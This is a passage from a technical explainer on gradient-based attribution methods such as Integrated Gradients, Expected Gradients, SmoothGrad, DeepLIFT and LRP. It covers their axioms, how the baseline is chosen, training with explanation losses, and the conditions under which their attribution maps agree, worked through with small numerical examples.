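# Gradient-based attribution methods: when their maps agree, and when training on one carries over to others

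## What the methods compute and how a model is trained against them

An attribution method takes a trained model and one of its predictions, and scores how much each part of the input mattered to that prediction. The parts, or features, may be pixels in an image, words in a text or columns in a table of loan applications. The scores for one prediction form an attribution map, which people usually draw as a heatmap when the input is an image. Gradient-based methods build the scores from derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input. Neural network software computes these quickly, since training also depends on derivatives. Developers read the maps to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a mark in the corner of the training images that happens to reveal the answer. They can also train a model until its maps look the way they want.

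Two methods can disagree about whether a past bankruptcy counted towards or against a model's rejection of a loan application. One of the 25 data scientists at US companies whom Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) described this case. Of the 25, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When two maps disagree, often neither is wrong, because the two methods compute different quantities.

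### The output, and an example to carry along

An attribution score always refers to a particular number that the model produces, and a classifier produces several. Its last layer produces a logit for each class, which can be any real number. A sigmoid (for two classes) or a softmax (for more) turns the logits into probabilities, and training losses mostly use the logarithm of the probability. The same method can give different maps for the logit, the probability and the log-probability.

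Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, prefer to explain the logit rather than the probability, because a feature can add more to the logit and still get a lower score for the probability. In their example, the logit is x₁ + x₂ and each input is compared with an input of zeros, where the probability is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets the whole rise of 0.5. At (100, 100) x₁ adds twice as much to the logit, but the probability is again almost 1 and the two features get 0.25 each.

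With plain gradients the effect is milder. The gradient of a sigmoid probability p equals the gradient of the logit times p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) plotted the gradients of probabilities and log-probabilities on toy data. The probability gradients were sharpest near the boundary between classes, while the log-probability gradients were more even inside each class's region. Anyone comparing two maps should first check that they explain the same output.

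From here on, f(x) stands for whichever output the user has chosen and x for the input, with features x₁, x₂ and so on. The running example is

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 1) + 0.5·x₂, at the input (2, 1).

The output there is 1.5. Feature x₁ raises the output one for one until x₁ reaches 1, then has no further effect. Feature x₂ adds half its value at every level. Beyond x₁ = 1, the derivative with respect to x₁ is zero even though raising x₁ to 1 increased the output. This is called saturation. The function is also a small neural network, because min(x₁, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁). ReLU(z), the most common building block of such networks, is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

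### The formulas

The plain gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, taken at the input itself:

Gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

At (2, 1) the gradient is (0, 0.5). Gradient × input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, which gives (2 × 0, 1 × 0.5), again (0, 0.5).

Gradient maps of image networks look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives jump about between images that no human eye could tell apart, and they proposed to average over such images:

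SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is an independent draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. On the SmoothGrad paper's image network, the maps looked best with σ at 10 to 20% of the pixel range, and using more than 50 draws made little visible difference. In the running example, the SmoothGrad score of x₁ is the probability that the noise pushes x₁ below 1, which is about 0.16 when σ = 1. This probability stays under 0.5 for any σ, so x₂ keeps the higher score.

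Integrated Gradients (IG), from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, needs a second input, the baseline x′, as a point of comparison. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With (0, 0) as the baseline, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 over the first half of the line to (2, 1) and 0 over the second half. Its average is 0.5, which is multiplied by the distance of 2 to give a score of 1. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 0.5 along the whole line and the distance is 1, so the map is (1, 0.5).

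Programs approximate the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough in most of their cases. Using too few can change the result considerably. With m = 1, their sum contains only the gradient at the input, so with a zero baseline it equals gradient × input. With m = 3, the example gives (0.67, 0.5). One can also use any other path from baseline to input, by multiplying the gradient at each point by the path's direction there and adding up the products. This whole family is called path methods.

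Expected Gradients (EG) removes the single baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average IG over baselines that come from the data, with p(x′) as their density:

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x′) · p(x′) dx′

This looks like one integral inside another. They noticed that both are averages, so that one expectation can cover them:

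EGᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

Here x′ is a random baseline, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that picks a point on the line from x′ to the input. To estimate a score, a program repeatedly draws a baseline and a point, computes one gradient per draw, and averages the results. Suppose the data contain only (0, 0) and (2, 1), equally often, and the input is (2, 1). Half the draws pick the input itself as the baseline and return (0, 0). The other half start at (0, 0) and return (2, 0.5) if the random point lies in the first half of the line, and (0, 0.5) otherwise. The average is (0.5, 0.25), which no single draw returns.

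EG resembles SmoothGrad. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares the two when EG's baselines are noisy copies of the input. EG then differs from SmoothGrad × input in two ways. It multiplies the gradient by the noise alone instead of the noisy image, and it takes gradients along the whole line between the input and its noisy copy instead of only at the noisy copy.

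DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a baseline, which they call the reference, but it does so at every unit inside the network. It runs the network on the baseline and records each unit's activation. It then runs a backward pass that works like ordinary backpropagation, except that their Rescale rule replaces the derivative at each nonlinearity with the ratio of the change in the unit's output to the change in its input. In the example, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 and x₁ gets a score of 1, as under IG.

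Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output value and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, among the units that fed into it. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) require the total to stay the same from layer to layer, and suggest giving each unit a share proportional to its activation times its weight. They stress that LRP is a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, so versions of it can give different results. In the example, the output of 1.5 is the sum of a constant 1, a ReLU output of 0, and 0.5 from x₂. Feature x₂ gets 0.5 if the constant takes a share and all 1.5 if only the units do, while x₁ gets nothing in either case.

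| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| IG from (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| EG, baselines (0, 0) and (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| DeepLIFT from (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| LRP, constant takes a share | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### A nudge or a share

The plain gradient ranks x₂ first, while IG and EG rank x₁ first. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each feature, and moving x₁ slightly from 2 doesn't change the output at all. IG divides the difference between f(2, 1) and f(0, 0) among the features, and x₁ accounts for 1 of the 1.5.

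Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call these local and global attribution. (Elsewhere, "local" often means explaining a single prediction, and every method here is local in that sense.) Their example uses a linear model, so saturation plays no part. The model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient, (1.05, 10), favours the second investment, which is the better place for the next dollar. But $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first investment and only $10,000 from the second. The rankings differ only because one map measures dollars returned per dollar invested and the other measures total dollars returned.

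Multiplying the gradient by the input turns a rate into an amount, which is why Ancona and colleagues count gradient × input among the global methods. It is a weak member of the group because the rate still comes from a single point. In the running example, x₁ gets 0 even though it contributed 1. Smilkov and colleagues add two reservations from work on images. The product often looks sharper than the gradient, but some of that sharpness may simply come from the image itself. Also, a pixel with value 0 always gets a score of 0, so if black is 0 and a classifier correctly finds a black ball on a white background, the map will not show the ball.

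Two maps of the same scores can also look different because one shows signed values and the other absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures with absolute values on ImageNet, a large photo collection, perhaps because the same ball may be darker than its background in one photo and lighter in another. Ancona and colleagues leave absolute-value maps out of their comparison because such maps don't distinguish evidence against the predicted class from evidence for it.

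### What the axioms require

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to evaluate attribution methods by experiment, but found no test that could distinguish a faulty method from a faulty model or unusual test data. They instead turned to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have.

Completeness is the requirement that the scores add up to the difference between two outputs:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′)

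Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves along the line and f changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate gives the total change in f, and integrating it term by term gives the IG scores, so the scores sum to the total change. In the example, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is f(2, 1) − f(0, 0). The EG scores sum to the difference between f(x) and the average output over the baselines. That average is (0 + 1.5)/2 = 0.75, so the difference is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, which matches 0.5 + 0.25. Completeness can also be used to check a numerical approximation. The three-point version of IG sums to 1.17 instead of 1.5, which shows that it needs more points.

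Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this test: when x₁ moves from 0 to 2 with x₂ fixed, the output rises by 1 but x₁ gets a score of 0. Any complete method passes because it must attribute the whole output difference to the one feature that changed. Second, a feature that has no effect on the function anywhere must get a score of zero. Many papers call this the dummy axiom, and both plain gradients and IG satisfy it. Erion and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the dummy axiom alone, so they say that plain gradients satisfy sensitivity.

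Implementation invariance means that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical maps, however different their wiring. Gradients and all path methods have this property because they depend only on the function, but DeepLIFT and LRP don't. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), whose outputs are always equal. At (3, 1), with zeros as the baseline, IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second, so DeepLIFT maps can differ because of wiring alone.

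These axioms rule out some methods but leave more than one. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, IG attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, the feature that limits it. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, attributes half to each feature. It averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to actual value. Both maps are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between them is "somewhat subjective".

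Later work found counterexamples to their claim that only path methods satisfy a certain set of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives repaired versions of the claim. One adds the axiom that no feature gets a negative score when moving any feature from baseline to input never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, dummy and linearity (the map of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their maps) are exactly the averages of path methods over paths that never double back. The paper also points out that IG doesn't always exist. For max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two features are equal at every point, so the partial derivatives that IG would integrate are undefined along the whole line.

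### How the baseline changes the question

Each share is part of the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, so the shares depend on the baseline. In the running example, IG from (0, 0) gives (1, 0.5). From (1, 0) it gives (0, 0.5), because x₁ starts on the flat stretch. From (0, 1) it gives (1, 0). All three maps are for the same prediction, and each is complete relative to its own baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they chose an all-black image, which matches the background. For DNA sequences they used the average frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence. They also observe that gradient × input implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

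Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal, such as a black image or an all-zero word embedding, and whose output is near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. A near-zero output is not enough, because a photo of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can have a score of zero for "elephant", and using it as the baseline would leave traces of it in the map.

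Zero often represents absence poorly, though. In a medical example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0, so blood sugar gets no score even though that level would be fatal. A black baseline likewise gives black pixels no score, and a baseline of any other single colour does the same to pixels of that colour. Of the alternatives the article considers, a blurred copy of the image represents missing information intuitively but favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. The image farthest from the input avoids giving any colour a zero score, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents absence. Random noise works better when one averages over many draws.

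Drawing baselines from the training data, as EG usually does, removes the fixed blind spot but requires more samples before the scores add up properly. It also replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution, which can matter just as much. If the baselines in the running example are (0, 0) and (1, 0) in equal parts, EG gives (0.5, 0.5). With three quarters of the weight on (1, 0), the map becomes (0.25, 0.5), and x₂ ranks first. An EG map is hard to interpret without a note of where the baselines came from, and two such maps are harder to compare.

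### Putting the map into the training loss

An explanation loss adds a penalty on unwanted maps to the ordinary training loss:

total loss(θ) = task loss(θ) + λ · Ω(Φ(θ, X))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, X for the training inputs, and Φ(θ, X) for the maps the chosen method produces. The penalty Ω turns those maps into one number, and λ sets the weight of that number relative to accuracy. Erion and colleagues wrote the loss in this general form, which allows any differentiable attribution method and any differentiable penalty.

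Ross and colleagues had earlier used one instance of it. For each training example, a person marks the features that should not matter, and the penalty is the sum of the squared gradients of the log-probabilities at those features. One of their test cases was a set of handwritten digits with a grey patch in a corner. The shade of the patch depended on the digit in the training images and was random in the test images. Without the penalty, their network relied on the patch and got 55% of the test images right, against 96% on ordinary digits. Ross and colleagues cite earlier work by Drucker and Le Cun, who in 1992 penalised the size of all input gradients to help a network generalise.

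Training updates θ using the derivative of the total loss with respect to θ. Because the loss depends on the map, which is made of derivatives with respect to x, this requires mixed second derivatives of the form ∂²f/∂θ∂x. The software runs one backward pass to compute the map, records that pass, and then runs a second backward pass through the record.

The effect of this training depends on the attribution method used in Φ. Suppose the running example has an adjustable weight, f = w·min(x₁, 1) + 0.5·x₂, starting at w = 1, and the developer wants the model to ignore x₁. At (2, 1) the plain gradient for x₁ is 0 for every w, so a squared penalty on it is also 0 and doesn't change w. The IG score from (0, 0) is w, so the penalty is w², its derivative is 2w, and each training step pushes w towards 0. With the two EG baselines from before, the score is w/2 and the penalty is w²/4. Its derivative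 is w/2, which pushes w in the same direction but a quarter as strongly. The plain gradient penalty would also push w towards 0 on training examples with x₁ below 1, where the gradient is w.

ReLU networks add a complication, because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero wherever it exists. For example, if the saturation level is also adjustable, min(x₁, 1) becomes min(x₁, c). At a given input, the plain gradient for x₁ is either 1 or 0, and a slight change in c doesn't change it, so penalizing it has no effect on c. The exact IG score from zero is c whenever c lies between 0 and x₁, so penalizing that score should lower c. But a program that approximates IG by a finite sum and differentiates it term by term gets a derivative of zero with respect to c, because the gradient in each term is also 1 or 0. A smooth activation function such as softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU, avoids this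 problem.

The training method is the one whose maps enter the loss. A checking method is one the developer keeps out of training and applies afterwards to see whether the effect of training also appears in its maps. If it does, the effect has transferred.

### Three strengths of method invariance

Some developers hope to go beyond transfer and train a model for which the user's choice of method no longer matters. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training of this sort, in which developers can set how much the methods disagree instead of discovering it later. The property they want is called method invariance, and it applies to a trained model together with a stated list of methods and a stated range of inputs. People can mean three different things by the term.

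The strongest claim, *same map*, is that all the listed methods give each feature the same score, within a stated tolerance, for every input in the range. Testing this requires scores in common units. A plain gradient is measured in output per unit of input and an IG score in units of output, so the claim has to include a conversion, such as multiplying the gradient by the distance from the baseline.

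*Same ranking* is the claim that the methods put the features in the same order, by signed or absolute score as specified. This is closer to how practitioners read maps. In the interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 24 of the 25 data scientists thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable. They looked at the set of top features (21 of them), the order among those (18) and whether each one counted for or against the prediction (19). Any claim about rankings needs to mention signs separately, because two maps can order the features identically by absolute score and still give the bankruptcy opposite signs.

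*Same verdict* means that the maps from all the listed methods pass, or all fail, a stated yes-or-no requirement, for instance that x₁ must account for less than 10% of the total absolute score. In the running example, the methods disagree on that requirement: the share of x₁ is 0% under the plain gradient, which passes, and 67% under both IG and EG, which fail. All three methods pass the requirement that x₂ have a positive score, even though no two of the maps are equal and the rankings conflict.

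In that example, IG and EG give the same ranking, but their scores all differ by a factor of two. Exactly equal maps guarantee equal rankings and equal verdicts. The guarantee is weaker when maps only have to match within a tolerance, since a small difference can move a score across a threshold. Maps with equal rankings can still lead to different verdicts. For example, (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.05) have the same order, but x₂ has a third of the total in the first and under 5% in the second, so only the second would meet a 10% limit on x₂'s share.

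## Conditions under which the maps must agree

For some kinds of model, two attribution methods return the same map at every input, whatever the weights. This agreement follows from the formulas and requires no training. An integrated gradients (IG) score is the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ times the average derivative along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The plain gradient is just the derivative at x. The two can therefore disagree because some features lie further from the baseline than others, even in a model without curvature, or because curvature makes the derivative change along the line.

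### Linear models

In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ at every point, so any average of it is also wᵢ. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both give wᵢ. Gradient × input gives wᵢxᵢ, and so does IG from a zero baseline, since the distance from zero is xᵢ. IG from another baseline gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Averaging that over baselines from the data replaces x′ᵢ with its mean:

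EGᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ)

The maps can disagree even in a linear model, which has no curvature. With weights w = (3, 1), data mean (1, 0), and input (1.1, 2), the plain gradient is (3, 1), gradient × input and zero-baseline IG are both (3.3, 2), and EG is (0.3, 2). EG ranks x₂ first because x₁ is close to its mean and so explains little of the difference from the average output. If x₁ were 0.9, its EG score would be −0.3 while its gradient stayed at 3, so even the signs would conflict. Dividing each EG score by the feature's value minus its mean gives the plain gradient.

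SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, also gives wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ) for a linear model if absent features take their values from the data. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports perfect rank agreement between SHAP, IG and gradient × (input − baseline) on a linear classifier. The paper rightly treats this as a check on its code, not as evidence that the methods agree in general, and reports that the three maps diverge on a ReLU network.

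Ancona and colleagues proved that five methods with a zero baseline all give wᵢxᵢ on a linear model: gradient × input, IG, DeepLIFT, a version of LRP, and occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and records how much the output falls. On linear models, the scores of any group of features also add up to the fall in output when the whole group is set to zero. Ancona and colleagues state that all five methods have this property only on models that are linear or behave linearly on the task. This claim is slightly too strong. The function |x₁| + |x₂| is not linear, because it bends at zero, but at (−2, 3) all five methods give (2, 3). Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by that feature's score, and setting both to zero lowers it by 5, the sum of the scores.

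Some of the methods agree under a weaker condition, which is that the features don't interact. The model is then additive, so f(x) = h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ), where each hᵢ may be nonlinear. The derivative with respect to xᵢ depends only on xᵢ, so every path from x′ to x gives the feature the same total, hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(x′ᵢ). All path methods, as well as occlusion and the Shapley value, return this score if they share a baseline. The running example, min(x₁, 1) + 0.5·x₂, is additive, and with the baseline (0, 0) these methods all give (1, 0.5) at the input (2, 1). Gradient × input still gives (0, 0.5), because agreement with a gradient taken at one point also requires the function to be linear between the baseline and the input.

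### Networks without biases

A function is positively homogeneous of degree k if multiplying the input by any positive number α multiplies the output by αᵏ. For such functions, IG from zero equals gradient × input divided by k. To prove this, differentiate both sides of f(αx) = αᵏ·f(x) with respect to xᵢ, writing ∂ᵢf for the partial derivative:

α · ∂ᵢf(αx) = αᵏ · ∂ᵢf(x), so ∂ᵢf(αx) = αᵏ⁻¹ · ∂ᵢf(x)

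The line from zero to x consists of the points αx, so the IG integral becomes

IGᵢ(x, 0) = xᵢ · ∂ᵢf(x) · ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂ᵢf(x)

The function x₁²·x₂ is homogeneous of degree 3. At (1, 2) its output is 2, its gradient (2x₁x₂, x₁²) is (4, 1), and gradient × input is (4, 2). Dividing by 3 gives the integrated gradients (IG) map from a zero baseline, (4/3, 2/3), which sums to 2, as completeness requires. Direct integration gives the same result. The derivatives at (α, 2α) are 4α² and α², which average 4/3 and 1/3 over the path, and multiplying these by the distances 1 and 2 gives 4/3 and 2/3. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) show that IG from a zero baseline splits a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, which also gives x₁ two thirds of the 2 and x₂ one third. For any homogeneous function of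 positive degree k, the two maps rank the features identically, and for k = 1 they are equal.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved this result and noted that a ReLU network has degree 1 if it has no biases, the constants that each layer adds. Doubling the input of such a network doubles the input of every unit in the first layer. A ReLU that was on stays on with twice the output, and one that was off stays off, so the next layer also receives doubled values, and so on up to the output. Max pooling and average pooling also double their outputs when their inputs double. The same units are on at every point between zero and x, so the gradient is constant along that line and the average gradient that IG computes equals the gradient at x. Biases break this scaling because they stay the same size when the input grows.

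The first term of the running example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁), contains two biases. Without them, it becomes −ReLU(−x₁), which is flat for every positive x₁. IG and gradient × input then both give (0, 0.5) at (2, 1). They agree because removing the biases changed the model so that x₁ no longer affects the output when it is positive.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) shows that the output of a ReLU network equals the sum of the gradient × input scores plus a term for each bias, which is the bias's value times the derivative of the output with respect to it. Gradient × input leaves out these bias terms. In the running example, the scores sum to 0.5 and the output is 1.5. The missing 1 comes from the constant at the output, while the bias inside the ReLU contributes nothing because that unit is off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods,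 lists gradient × input as complete only for linear models, but the scores also sum to the output in bias-free ReLU networks, most of which aren't linear.

Hesse and colleagues trained three well-known image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without bias terms, and compared gradient × input with zero-baseline IG on the validation images. For each input feature, they divided the absolute difference between the two scores by the absolute IG score, then averaged over features and images. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest outputs.

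| Network | Difference, with biases | Difference, without | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The ResNet-50 is a variant without normalisation layers. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues attribute the small differences that remain between the maps to the numerical approximation of IG. The differences for the ordinary networks are very large. A map of zeros would score 100%, so by this measure gradient × input on VGG16 was barely closer to IG than an empty map. However, the measure can exaggerate disagreement, because a feature whose IG score is close to zero can add an enormous percentage. The average also doesn't show how often the two maps ranked the pixels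 differently.

When Hesse and colleagues lowered image contrast by multiplying the images by a factor below 1, an ordinary AlexNet lost much of its accuracy. The bias-free version lost none because it is homogeneous, so all its logits shrank by the same factor and kept their order.

The result covers logits but not probabilities, because softmax is not homogeneous. It requires activation functions made of two straight pieces that meet at zero, which excludes sigmoid and tanh. The softmax in language models' attention layers also breaks it. A bias-free network must output zero for an input of zero, which may not suit some tasks. Hesse and colleagues wanted these networks mainly to reduce the computation needed to train with an explanation loss.

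The equality also requires a zero baseline, so it doesn't extend to EG. The line from any other baseline to x doesn't usually pass through zero, and units can switch on or off along it. For the bias-free network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), gradient × input and IG from zero both give (2, −1). On the line from (0, 2), the unit is off for the first two thirds, so the average gradient is (1/3, −1/3). Multiplying this by the difference between the input and the baseline, (2, −1), gives an IG map of (2/3, 1/3), in which the score of x₂ has changed sign. If EG draws these two baselines equally often, its map is (4/3, −1/3).

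### LRP and DeepLIFT

Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP and DeepLIFT, which pass scores back through the layers, are both modified versions of backpropagation. They considered ε-LRP, which divides a unit's relevance in proportion to each contribution to its total input, including the bias. The ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and the proof ignores it. If a unit has total input z, activation function σ and output σ(z), an incoming activation a with weight w receives the share w·a/z of the relevance σ(z), which is a · w · σ(z)/z. Ordinary backpropagation followed by multiplication by a would give a · w · σ′(z). So ε-LRP is gradient × input with σ(z)/z in place of each derivative σ′(z). DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces σ′(z) with (σ(z) − σ(z′))/(z − z′), where z′ is the unit's input under the baseline, and multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ instead of xᵢ.

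The conditions for agreement follow from comparing these ratios:

- For a ReLU, σ(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, exactly like the derivative. On any ReLU network, with or without biases, ε-LRP equals gradient × input.
- If the network has no biases and σ(0) = 0, a zero baseline makes every z′ zero. DeepLIFT's ratio then reduces to σ(z)/z, so DeepLIFT equals ε-LRP. This covers tanh as well as ReLU.

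Gradient × input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and IG all return the same map on a bias-free ReLU network if the baseline is zero. With tanh, gradient × input no longer matches the other three. For the single unit tanh(x) at x = 2, the others give the whole output of 0.96, but gradient × input gives 0.14 because the curve is already flat there. With a sigmoid, σ(0) is 0.5, so ε-LRP's ratio of output to input grows without limit near zero. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the derivative never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found in experiments that ε-LRP produced no meaningful maps for sigmoid and softplus networks.

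DeepLIFT and IG agree exactly in networks with one hidden layer and a plain weighted sum as output. Along IG's straight path, the input to each hidden unit changes at a constant rate, so the unit's average derivative is its change in output divided by its change in input, which is DeepLIFT's ratio. This is why the two methods gave the same map in the running example. With a second hidden layer, the inputs to its units no longer change at a constant rate, and DeepLIFT's product of each layer's averages differs from IG's average of the product. Sundararajan and colleagues' pair of equivalent networks has this extra layer, and there DeepLIFT gave two different maps while IG gave only one.

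On several image and text models, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated IG well, especially on simple models. It failed where a network multiplies activations together, as LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) do. The researchers illustrate the problem with the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1), with a zero baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1 and IG gives (0.75, 0.25). DeepLIFT in their formulation gives (1, 1), which sums to 2, twice the rise in output.

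### A bound for smooth models

Most networks are neither linear nor homogeneous. If the function is smooth, one can still limit how far IG lies from the gradient. Suppose that ∂ᵢf has the Lipschitz constant Lᵢ along the line, which means that its values at two points never differ by more than Lᵢ times the distance between the points. Subtracting (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵢf(x) from the IG formula gives

IGᵢ(x, x′) − (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵢf(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) − ∂ᵢf(x)] dα

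The point on the line at α lies at a distance of (1 − α) · ‖x − x′‖ from x, so the bracket is at most Lᵢ · (1 − α) · ‖x − x′‖ in size. The integral of 1 − α from 0 to 1 is ½, and therefore

|IGᵢ(x, x′) − (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂ᵢf(x)| ≤ ½ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| · ‖x − x′‖ · Lᵢ

The factor ½ can't be any smaller. For f(x) = x² with a zero baseline, IG gives x², the gradient times the distance is 2x², and L is 2. The difference is x², which equals the bound.

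In a linear model, Lᵢ is zero and IG coincides with the gradient-times-distance map. Otherwise, moving the baseline halfway towards the input cuts the bound on their difference to a quarter. If feature i scores higher than feature j in the gradient-times-distance map by more than the sum of their two bounds, it also scores higher under IG. Averaging over the baselines shows that EGᵢ differs from (xᵢ − meanᵢ) · ∂ᵢf(x) by at most ½ · Lᵢ times the average of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| · ‖x − x′‖. When a model has little curvature, EG is therefore close to the gradient times the distance from the mean, not to the plain gradient.

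For images, the guarantee is often weak because ‖x − x′‖ is large. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a mid-grey colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is 194 away from a black one. The gradient would have to change very slowly for the bound to be useful at that distance.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, on sufficiently smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity gives gradient × input plus a remainder, which vanishes if the model is linear. The paper suggests that known faults of gradient × input, such as its tendency to act like an edge detector, may therefore carry over to those methods.

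### Why ReLU networks need a different argument

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant within each piece and can jump at the boundaries between pieces, so a line that crosses such a jump has no finite Lᵢ. Second derivatives can't replace Lᵢ in the bound. In the running example they are zero wherever they exist, which would give a bound of zero, but IG and gradient × input differ by 1 on x₁.

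IG scores can jump between nearby inputs on such networks. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows this with |x₁ − x₂| and a zero baseline. The IG score of x₁ is −1 at (1, 1.01) and +1 at (1, 0.99), although the output is 0.01 at both points. Gradient × input makes the same jump because the function is homogeneous. The two methods can still agree without the bound, but smoothness can't be the reason.

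One can instead count the pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents an algorithm that finds every point where the line from baseline to input crosses into a new piece. One gradient per piece is then enough to compute IG exactly:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Σᵣ λᵣ · gᵣᵢ

Here λᵣ is the fraction of the line that lies in piece r, and gᵣᵢ is the derivative with respect to xᵢ there. The difference between IG and the gradient times the distance is therefore at most the product of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, the fraction of the line outside the final piece, and the largest gap between the derivative at x and the derivative in any other piece. In the running example this bound is 2 × ½ × 1 = 1, which equals the actual difference. If the line stays in one piece, the maps are equal.

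Another option is to replace each ReLU with a softplus. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG on a ReLU network is the limit of IG on softplus versions of it as the softplus gets sharper. The smooth bound applies to each softplus network but doesn't carry over to the ReLU network in the limit. A softplus with sharpness β has a maximum second derivative of β/4, so the Lipschitz constant can grow indefinitely as the approximation improves.

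### The methods as local linear fits

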